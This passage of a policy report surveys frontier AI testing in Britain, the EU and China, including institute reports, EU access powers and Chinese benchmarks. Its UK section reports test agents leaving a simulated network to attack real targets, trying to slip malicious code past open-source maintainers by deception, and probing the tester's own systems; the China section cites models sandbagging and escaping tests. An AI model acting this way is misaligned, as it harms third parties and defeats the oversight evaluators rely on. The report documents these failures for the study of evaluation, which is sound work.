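The *Trends Report* doesn't name the models or companies behind its results. Readers can learn that one model took 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as another, but not which models they were. The institute says it wanted to show trends, not compare developers. Leaving out the names also spares companies embarrassment, which may help keep them cooperating.

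In 2026 the institute began to publish reports on individual models much more often.

| Date | Publication | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Two joint tests with the US institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 |
| November 2025 | Tests for misaligned behaviour | Three Claude models |
| December 2025 | *Frontier AI Trends Report* | None |
| April 2026 | Two cyber evaluations | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 |
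| July 2026 | Cheating study | Three OpenAI and two Anthropic models |
| July 2026 | Joint cyber test with CAISI | Kimi K3 |
| September 2026 | Test for unsanctioned attacks | GPT-6 Astra |

The institute had named models before, but mostly in joint work or in studies of behaviour. Its newer reports show how well specific American models can hack, which a bank or foreign regulator cannot learn from CAISI's publications since June 2026.

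The named reports are nearly all about cyber capabilities or misbehaviour. The institute's list of publications has no report from 2026 on how much help a named model gives with biological or chemical weapons, although the institute tests for this. To prevent misuse, it also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks and some of its methods. Another government therefore can't make much use of the scores unless the institute shares the questions in confidence.

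### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a system running a cyber test. An AI agent had gone beyond the simulated network it was supposed to attack and had targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

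According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
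| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These rates apply only to an unusual set-up. The developers' cyber filters were off, with their permission, and the agents could use the open internet to download tools. The institute also misconfigured the task in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed no permitted solution existed. This error explains only part of the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed which networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not specify what they could do on the internet.

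The institute handled the discovery well. It stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and told the public a week later, on 4 August, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported. Another testing organisation disclosed similar incidents the same day. The institute listed its mistakes, published a technical report and contacted the people affected. Few organisations volunteer this much about an embarrassing failure, and evaluators elsewhere could check their own tests for the same weaknesses.

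Its precautions beforehand were much worse. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, so some may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. Nobody was monitoring the agents as they worked, and the alert came from general security software.

The institute had also had a warning. Its cheating study, published on 21 July, describes an earlier test that a mistake had made impossible to solve. The model tried to get into the institute's testing systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The institute then strengthened its own systems but did too little to protect others, and it still gave agents internet access in the test that went wrong days later. In its incident report, the institute concedes that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable.

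| Promised in August | What the institute has since reported |
|---|---|
| Tight limits on internet access | Security changes made by 1 October, with some work remaining |
| Monitoring that can stop an agent during a test | Covered by the same general update |
| Checks that tasks can be solved as intended | No separate result by late October |
| A search of past tests for similar behaviour | No separate result by late October |
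| An independent review by METR | Scope still under discussion in August; no review listed by late October |

METR's review may be the most important item still pending, because the institute has so far mostly investigated itself. METR is not a complete outsider, since it tests the same companies' models and faces similar risks in its own work, but it has no reason to protect the institute's reputation.

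The institute published a further analysis on 23 October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which it replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, which weakens the explanation that it acted only because it thought everything was simulated. Newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real work.

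The incident could affect the institute's future access to models. Its capability tests depend on developers letting it remove protections, and a company might reasonably hesitate to allow that for a tester that had lost control of its agents. But the companies have had similar failures themselves, which makes it harder for them to refuse on those grounds. Tighter network controls also make the tests less realistic, since a real attacker can download tools, and may lower the agents' scores.

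### How dependent is the institute?

Two months after the incident, the institute did temporarily lose early access to new models, but reportedly because of a White House request. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. The White House wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

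The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper stories, and the restriction may have lasted longer. An American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", and Kelly writes that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

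Seventeen days is long for pre-release testing, since testers often get a week or less. The institute could have tested a model after its release, like any other customer, but only with the model's safeguards on and too late to influence the launch.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude from the episode that Britain can no longer take privileged access for granted. Like METR, the institute has a reason to avoid conflict with developers. It could soften a harsh report, delay publication or leave out the company's name, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

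Beaumont gave the institute's side of the argument in December 2025, before the episode. He wrote that developers keep cooperating because its evaluations are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk". In other words, the companies benefit because they can learn about weaknesses before criminals find them. For example, tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of weaknesses in their protections against biological misuse.

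The record since then partly supports him. In 2026 the institute reported that every model in its cheating study had tried to cheat, and it contradicted OpenAI's favourable picture of Astra while the American restriction was reportedly still in place. A tester afraid of the companies would probably have published neither. But the argument is strongest for safeguard tests, where the company can fix a flaw and take credit for the fix. It is less convincing for a finding that a model is too dangerous to release, since the company would lose a great deal from it. No such finding has publicly tested the institute's independence.

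Good work also does not protect the institute from a foreign government. OpenAI and Anthropic apparently stopped sharing models because the White House asked them to, regardless of what they thought of the institute's tests. A British law could require companies that sell in the United Kingdom to provide early access, which would help if a company lost interest. But if the White House repeated its request, the companies would have to disobey one of the two governments or delay their British launch.

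Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose reducing the risk by giving the institute more work that doesn't depend on early access. It could set requirements for private firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and build on Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. It could also research ways to verify what AI developers and agents are doing. These are sensible uses of its expertise, and the British government can carry them out without anyone's permission, but ministers would not learn from them what an unreleased model can do.

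## European Union: the AI Office and its contractors

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a legal right to test AI models. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models and lets the European Commission demand access to check them. The Commission's AI Office has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. But the AI Office has a small safety team and buys much of its testing expertise from outside, partly from the United States.

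### What the Act asks of developers

The evaluation duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will, so the AI Office may hear about a model while it is still in training.

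Article 55 of the Act then requires the company to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists systemic risks that include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as in Britain and the United States, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

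The Act also covers open-weight models. It spares open-source developers some paperwork, but not if their model poses systemic risk. A Chinese company that offers such a model in Europe therefore has the same evaluation duties as OpenAI. The American classified process does not cover open models. Enforcing the Act would be harder once people have downloaded copies of a model.

Most large developers plan to show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which turns the Act's general duties into specific steps. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed any of it. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act but must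 show in some other way that it has met them.

Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model's risks, tests and protections. The report is roughly equivalent to a system card, but it goes to a regulator that can ask for more information. The public may see only a summary.

### What the Commission can do

| Article | Power over developers of general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 89 | Monitor whether they comply, and take complaints from companies that build on their models |
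| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access |
| 93 | Request compliance or new protections, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| 101 | Impose fines |

The developers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the powers over general-purpose models still took effect on time. The only remaining delay is for models already on sale before August 2025, which have until August 2027 to comply. This matters little for frontier risk, since developers have replaced most of those models with stronger ones.

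The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

In July 2026 the European Commission adopted detailed rules on access, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which came into force on 10 August. The Commission can demand a model's weights and source code, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state during a test. It can ask for everything the developer's own employees can use. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do, so that the company can't learn the questions and prepare its next model for them.

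On paper, this is the highest level of access, well above what UK AISI or OpenAI's embedded assessors get. The Commission sets the terms and the deadline.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to use this access for two purposes. The Office can check whether a developer has complied, but only if the information already requested was insufficient. It can also investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. In both cases, it must first consult the board of member-state representatives. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for the model.

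The consequences of a bad evaluation are clearer in the EU than in Britain or the United States. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request new protections. The Commission can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In an emergency, the July rules let it keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, provided there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage.

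Testing capacity matters because a regulator that can't run a convincing evaluation will struggle to show the "substantiated concern" that justifies a demand for specific protections. Such a regulator can still demand paperwork and punish a company for not doing its duty.

### Rules for outside evaluators

A company that signs the Code of Practice must run its own tests on a model with systemic risk and, except in two situations, also have independent outsiders evaluate it.

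One exception applies when the new model is at least as safe as a model that has already gone through a full assessment. Among other things, the new model must score no higher than the earlier model on quick tests of the relevant capability. The exception is useful for smaller or cheaper versions of an existing model, but a stronger flagship will rarely qualify.

The other is that the company searched early for a qualified evaluator but found none. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call lasting 20 business days. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it can still release the model.

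This second exception could matter a lot, because there are few qualified evaluators and even METR is small. If the AI Office demands more independence or experience, fewer organisations will qualify, and a developer can more easily say that none was available.

Under the Code, an evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models, good information security and a willingness to protect trade secrets. The AI Office is still working out what these requirements should mean in practice. In June it invited experts to an online workshop, tentatively set for 15 July, on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) required applicants to show experience of high-quality evaluations or a record of influential writing on evaluations. Members of the AI Office's existing network of evaluators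 could submit a shorter application.

The workshop covered only evaluators whom developers engage. For experts whom the Commission itself appoints, the July rules already include an independence test. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months and earlier appointments by the Commission. The developer can object to an expert it considers unqualified or not independent.

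These factors don't automatically disqualify anyone, which is probably wise, because the people who know most about testing frontier models often learned it by working with developers. A strict ban would leave the Commission to choose from people with little practice. But because the rule is flexible, a developer could challenge an evaluator over contracts with the developer's competitors, or even with the developer itself.

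### The €9.08 million tender

The Commission has also hired contractors to build tests and advise it on risks. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice divides the work into six lots, five of which cover specific risks. The budgets below come from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post by a procurement adviser who wanted more AI safety groups to apply.

| Lot | Subject | Budget | Winner | Where it is based |
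|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, with SecureBio and SaferAI | United States; SaferAI is in France |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million | Unclear | Unclear |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | Unclear | Unclear |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Leader unclear; FAR.AI is a subcontractor | United States (FAR.AI) |
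| 5 | Harm to society, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group | Offices in several European countries |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Unclear | Unclear |

FAR.AI and Technopolis both announced their contracts in February 2026. It is harder to establish who won the cyber and loss-of-control work. Incidents with AI agents have since made those two risks the most politically pressing.

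Contractors on the five risk lots do similar work. They first hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how a harm might occur and to set thresholds for concern. Then they adapt existing public tests and write new ones. They also produce a standard procedure and a template for reporting results, brief the AI Office on new models and incidents, and, on request, run more demanding exercises such as uplift studies.

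The thresholds may be the most valuable part, because there has been no agreed number for verdicts like Anthropic's on CB-2. A regulator with its own thresholds could at least ask why a company's verdict differs from the one those thresholds imply. The workshops won't remove the uncertainty about what a test score means for a real attack, but the company that wants to sell the model would no longer be the only one interpreting the score.

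The new tests are to be private to the Commission. This has the same advantages and drawbacks as Gray Swan's private questions, except that other governments may also want the tests and can use them only if the Commission shares them.

The lot on weapons depends heavily on expertise from outside the EU. FAR.AI, which leads it, is an American non-profit that does research on AI safety and tries to break models' protections. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists two partners. SecureBio, also American, covers biology and has a similar contract with CAISI. SaferAI, in Paris, covers risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance; Nemesys Insights, which provides knowledge of the weapons; and Equistamp, which builds the tests.

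The Commission had few European alternatives, since most well-known independent evaluators are American. The procurement adviser complained in 2025 that EU contracts for AI work kept going to the same consultancies, which could handle the paperwork but didn't understand AI. The Commission did choose specialists for at least the weapons lot.

Buying from abroad is risky, however, because the White House could put pressure on American contractors, as it did on developers over British testing. Some of these contractors also work for the US government. The risk seems smaller than the risk to model access, because European staff will keep the finished tests and can learn to run them. But they will probably still need the contractors to update the tests and interpret surprising results.

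SecureBio's work with Anthropic and OpenAI also shows how hard the independence test could be to apply. The Commission can use the group's help to write questions, but it would have to weigh these relationships before asking SecureBio to evaluate either company's models.

The team for the lot on harm to society looks more European. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, works with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult and Spark, along with academics from Leiden and Oxford. Their project runs until the end of 2028. Technopolis earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, so it knows the rules well but is less likely than a newcomer to notice their weaknesses.

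The tender's €9.08 million over three years is modest for work of this kind, at about €3 million a year compared with roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI. The weapons lot gets about €600,000 a year for six organisations, which could pay for a few specialists and some new tests but not for many large studies with human participants. These figures exclude the AI Office's own staff, so the whole European effort is larger.

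### Testing in France, Germany and other member states

National authorities supervise most AI systems under the Act, but only the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so member states have little legal reason to build laboratories for frontier testing. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point for supervision, according to 高.

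France has gone furthest. In January 2025, shortly before the international AI summit in Paris, the government set up INESIA, its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. INESIA coordinates four existing bodies instead of running its own laboratory. They are the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers INESIA together with a directorate of the economy ministry.

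INESIA gives France security specialists and people who have tested other kinds of AI for years, without the expense of a new agency. It has also taken part in international joint tests. But it doesn't seem to have published anything like UK AISI's reports on how well a named frontier model can hack. It has no powers under Article 92, so it would need the developer's agreement, or the Commission's help, to test a closed model with its protections off.

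Germany didn't create a comparable institute when France did. Its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes advice on the security of language models, including how attackers can manipulate them. That expertise would be useful for safeguard tests, but measuring whether a model could help someone build a weapon is a different task. German researchers also contribute through the EU's Scientific Panel, which has 60 experts and helps develop evaluation methods. Two of its members are from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026).

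### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of any model under Article 92, or announced that it has started one. It has taken part in joint tests with other governments' institutes, but these were mainly about improving methods and had no legal consequences for developers.

The AI Office took its first formal step under the new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect. It sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers in Europe, had found the AI Office very cooperative until then and concluded that it now expects companies to have their documents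 ready.

The requests may lead to an evaluation, because the AI Office can test a company for compliance only after finding its information insufficient. A satisfactory answer could also end the matter. Outsiders will have trouble telling which has happened, since the Commission must protect trade secrets and has not published the answers or a list of the companies it is examining.

Most of what the AI Office has made public concerns how the system will work, including the Code, the rules on access and the appointment of the Scientific Panel. It has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers at AI companies. The whistleblower channel could partly make up for a lack of testers, because an employee may know about a dangerous result that the company left out of its report.

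The Commission has become more forceful in public. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before. However, Regnier was describing the Commission's powers and did not announce an evaluation.

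### Legal power without testers

Critics doubt that the AI Office can make much use of its powers. It has 145 staff, but only 38 work in the AI safety team, a Commission official told Soares. Another 34 work on regulation and compliance. These people have to read the companies' reports, manage the contractors and prepare cases that lawyers for some of the world's richest companies may challenge in court. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

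Pay is part of the problem. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft the Act, warned in 2025 that public authorities were losing technical experts to companies that pay better. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* quotes him as saying that regulators need "real experts" to supervise AI companies. UK AISI has attracted such people on public salaries, so the problem can be solved, but AISI had far more money and an early start.

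Others object that the Commission has acted too slowly. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

That attack also exposed a possible gap in the law. It happened during a test, and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. But under the Commission's guidelines, developers should manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run. It is unclear which principle would apply in a dispute. If the exemption is broad, the EU has strong powers over models on the market but weak ones over models that companies are still developing or use only internally.

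The Commission's defenders can reply that a regulator doesn't need to repeat every test. The Act puts the work and cost of evaluation on the developers, and 38 specialists may be enough to read their reports and examine the few that look wrong. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups urging the Commission to act early, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on them instead of spreading its staff thinly. The Office can also appoint outside experts or call on its contractors when it needs more people.

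This is a good argument for routine supervision. Financial regulators, for example, don't redo a bank's accounts every year. The argument is weaker when a developer has missed or played down something its model can do, because a reader of the company's report would see nothing wrong. Finding such a capability takes people skilled at drawing out everything a model can do, and the AI Office has not shown publicly that it or its contractors can do this under a legal deadline.

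The threat of a test may still be useful before anyone carries one out. A developer that knows the Commission could demand its weights has a stronger reason to report results honestly than it would under a voluntary system. How much stronger depends on whether companies believe the Commission would use that power. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump said it would pay "a very big price", so an evaluation that led to the withdrawal of an American model could start a trade dispute. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules.

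## China: state-linked testing and certification

China requires companies to assess their generative AI services and register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, before the public can use them. Neither the United States nor the European Union has this requirement. The assessment mostly covers the text a chatbot produces, not whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Testing for more dangerous capabilities is largely voluntary, and the state-linked bodies that do it publish few of their results.

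### Registration with the Cyberspace Administration

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to be assessed. These assessments focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive content, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The final rules were looser than the draft because the government also wanted AI to help the economy recover from the pandemic lockdowns.

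TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote the standard for these tests. The tests cover bias, privacy violations and political content, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the American think tank IAPS. Under the 2024 version of the standard, a company prepares at least 2,000 test questions and checks a sample of the model's answers, and at least 90% of the sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should. The 5% limit stops companies from passing by making the model refuse anything that touches on politics.

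The company can run the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. A local office of the Cyberspace Administration then reviews the results and can put its own questions to the model before accepting the registration.

A model could pass all of these tests and still be very good at breaking into computer networks, because they don't measure that. TC260 mentioned "long-term risks" in an early draft of the standard, including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. When the committee began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, it left these risks out of the first draft.

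The rules also apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover a model that a company uses internally. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, says Chinese regulation doesn't require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) of frontier models. It relies mainly on researchers to act ethically and report problems to the government. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, relays Zhang's remarks in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

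### CAICT's voluntary programme

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the industry ministry, has a broader testing programme. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and recruits companies for testing through the industry alliance it leads.

CAICT announces a batch of tests, and companies register the products they want it to assess. After testing, it issues certificates and publishes results. The first batch of 2026, scheduled for testing in June and July, included tests of coding models, AI smartphones, AI agents and the platforms on which companies develop large models.

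A certificate probably helps a company sell to cautious customers, which gives it a reason to take part. But a company that expects a bad result can choose not to, so registered products may be safer than average. CAICT can partly avoid this problem by testing open-weight models.

Most of the published results don't name the model, so customers can't avoid the models that did badly and other testers can't check the findings. For example, CAICT reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content 200% more often when testers tried to induce it. That means the rate tripled, but a rise from 1% to 3% would matter much less than one from 20% to 60%.

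In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new kind of content risk. Most foreign evaluators would search the model's reasoning for signs of deception rather than sensitive content.

### The test of 15 coding models

CAICT's published test most relevant to frontier risk covered 15 open-source coding models in July 2025. Nine came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model controllable risk, three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk.

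It published the full results in November 2025. The figures below come from AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Writing code from a description in words | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
| Rewriting existing code | Models resisted malicious requests 53.7% of the time |
| Explaining code in words | Some errors, but less potential for misuse |

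The models also refused fewer than 40% of requests when testers used more advanced tricks to get past their protections.

These results reflect both the models' capabilities and their safeguards. Users can train the refusals out of open models, so 32.7% may well understate what a determined attacker could get. But working attack code can be simple and easy for ordinary security software to stop. Unlike UK AISI's simulated attacks, the test doesn't show whether any of the models could break into a defended network.

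CAICT's ratings also don't mean the same thing as those in American safety frameworks. They combine misuse with malfunctions, such as faulty code and invented facts, so a model that CAICT rates "high risk" isn't necessarily comparable to one that OpenAI rates High for cybersecurity.

CAICT's other published benchmark results from 2025 were narrower. The first-quarter tests covered only hallucination, or models making things up. All 15 models tested hallucinated more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The original benchmark had included topics such as a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". Ding first concluded that the programme had shrunk, then corrected himself after finding the coding tests.

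In a November 2025 report, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control of a future, more general AI medium-low priority, judging it very severe but unlikely in the near term. The report doesn't discuss chemical or biological weapons, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed those risks. According to the report, foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

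The ranking is harder to defend now than it would have been in 2025. In 2026, AI agents broke out of tests in several countries and attacked real systems, so a milder form of loss of control is no longer a distant prospect.

### What Benchmark 2.0 added

On 10 February 2026, less than three months after that report, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. It keeps the original tests of content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications, and adds three areas. The table, based mainly on AI Safety in China, compares the benchmark's scope with the results CAICT has published.

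| Part of the benchmark | What it covers | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Original areas | Content, resistance to attacks, applications | Several rounds since 2024, mostly without names |
| Frontier safety | Self-awareness, deception, loss of control, misuse in dangerous fields | None apparent |
| Specific settings | Energy, finance, transport and similar fields | None apparent |
| Agents | AI agents and the platforms that run them | Agents on personal devices, early 2026 |

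In the agent tests, CAICT found that the systems rarely produced harmful content, but many didn't reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. A model that refuses to describe a crime may still help commit one if the request looks like an ordinary job. The results suggest that the content tests for registration reveal little about how safely an agent acts.

Other governments would most like to see the frontier part of the new benchmark. The categories CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the benchmark, and it gave no date for the rest. It may have run frontier tests privately, but outsiders can't tell how it measures deception, how hard it tries to draw out a model's full abilities or what score it would consider worrying. Benchmark 2.0 is good evidence that CAICT takes these risks more seriously than before, but it doesn't yet provide evidence about any Chinese model.

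### TC260's AI safety working group

TC260's standards help determine what Chinese testers look for, though it does not test models itself. On 20 March 2026 it announced a working group for AI safety, WG9. Until then, a group that also handled other new technologies, such as quantum computing, had done most of this work.

| Role | Person | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Lab, which runs its own frontier risk tests |
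| Vice-chair | Zhang Zhen | CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team |
| Vice-chair | Wei Kai | CAICT |
| Vice-chair | Sheng Xiaobao | Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security |
| Vice-chair | Hou Yuanwei | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center |

The working group brings together two organisations that test AI models, along with the police ministry's researchers and two cybersecurity bodies. Outside researchers have linked one member, the evaluation centre, to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In the United States, comparable expertise is split among CAISI, the NSA and CISA. The group may help Chinese agencies agree on definitions and methods, but it gives them no new power over developers.

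At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring international recognition of test results. Four days later, TC260 published more immediate priorities, including agent safety, safety guardrails, data protection, chatbots that imitate people, and ways to grade the security of AI applications. Work on agents and guardrails could help address loss of control and misuse, but no item on the list specifically concerns weapons or deception.

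The committee can move quickly when it has political support. It published the first version of its safety governance framework in September 2024 and a plan for the standards to implement it four months later. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were already in force by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does. However, frontier tests are harder to write than these first content standards because there's less agreement on how to measure the risk.

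### What Framework 3.0 says about evaluation

TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. It prepared the framework with research institutes, companies and the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, under the Administration's guidance, according to China's state news agency (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

The 2025 version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* called for an AI safety assessment system and warned that models could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 (2026) adds a warning that models may deceive evaluators and hide what they can do. It cites industry reports of models that recognised a test and deliberately performed worse, and of others that escaped a test environment and broke into real systems to improve their scores. The framework treats such behaviour as a challenge to the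 effectiveness of safety evaluation.

This is close to the concerns of UK AISI and Apollo Research. It also raises doubts about China's most common kind of testing, in which an evaluator asks a model questions and grades the answers.

According to the framework, developers of closed models design the protections alone and outsiders can hardly check them, while users of open models can remove the protections and the developer can't repair every copy. The framework doesn't itself give any agency the power to require testing before release.

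Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework, said evaluation under the framework should combine companies' own assessments, third-party checks, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. Li also said testers should adjust their methods as the technology changes. The comments appear in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), on the website of China's national radio.

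The same article quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, as saying that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails. These are fairly basic checks. If China still lacks regular tests of guardrails, it probably has even less routine testing for deception or help with weapons.

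Li's three layers resemble the European system, except that the Chinese framework isn't binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, still expects it to affect companies, because regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising them (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). A Chinese company that depends on the Cyberspace Administration to register its products has good reason to follow the regulator's advice, even when it's formally voluntary.

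### Why CnAISDA does not test models

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Its founders described it as China's version of an AI safety institute, but it is a network of existing organisations and, unlike UK AISI, doesn't test models itself.

The association's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab. Tsinghua has a central role, and the association's address and telephone number are both at the university. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, mostly supports industry and had previously done little international work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent the interests of AI development alongside the members concerned with safety.

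China chose this structure partly because of competition between institutes. Before the launch, groups in Beijing and Shanghai had set up their own, and several seemed to be trying to become the national one. With a network, the government didn't have to choose between them. China could also join international discussions on frontier AI without placing new testing duties on its companies while it was relying on them for economic growth.

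The network's leaders include people who have influence in Beijing and take catastrophic risks seriously. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, has warned that humanity could be "eliminated" if it does nothing about powerful AI. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. But the network's exact relationship with the government is unclear, and neither man can use it to make a company hand over a model. A foreign institute that wants to compare test results would have to work with CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab or another member that runs tests.

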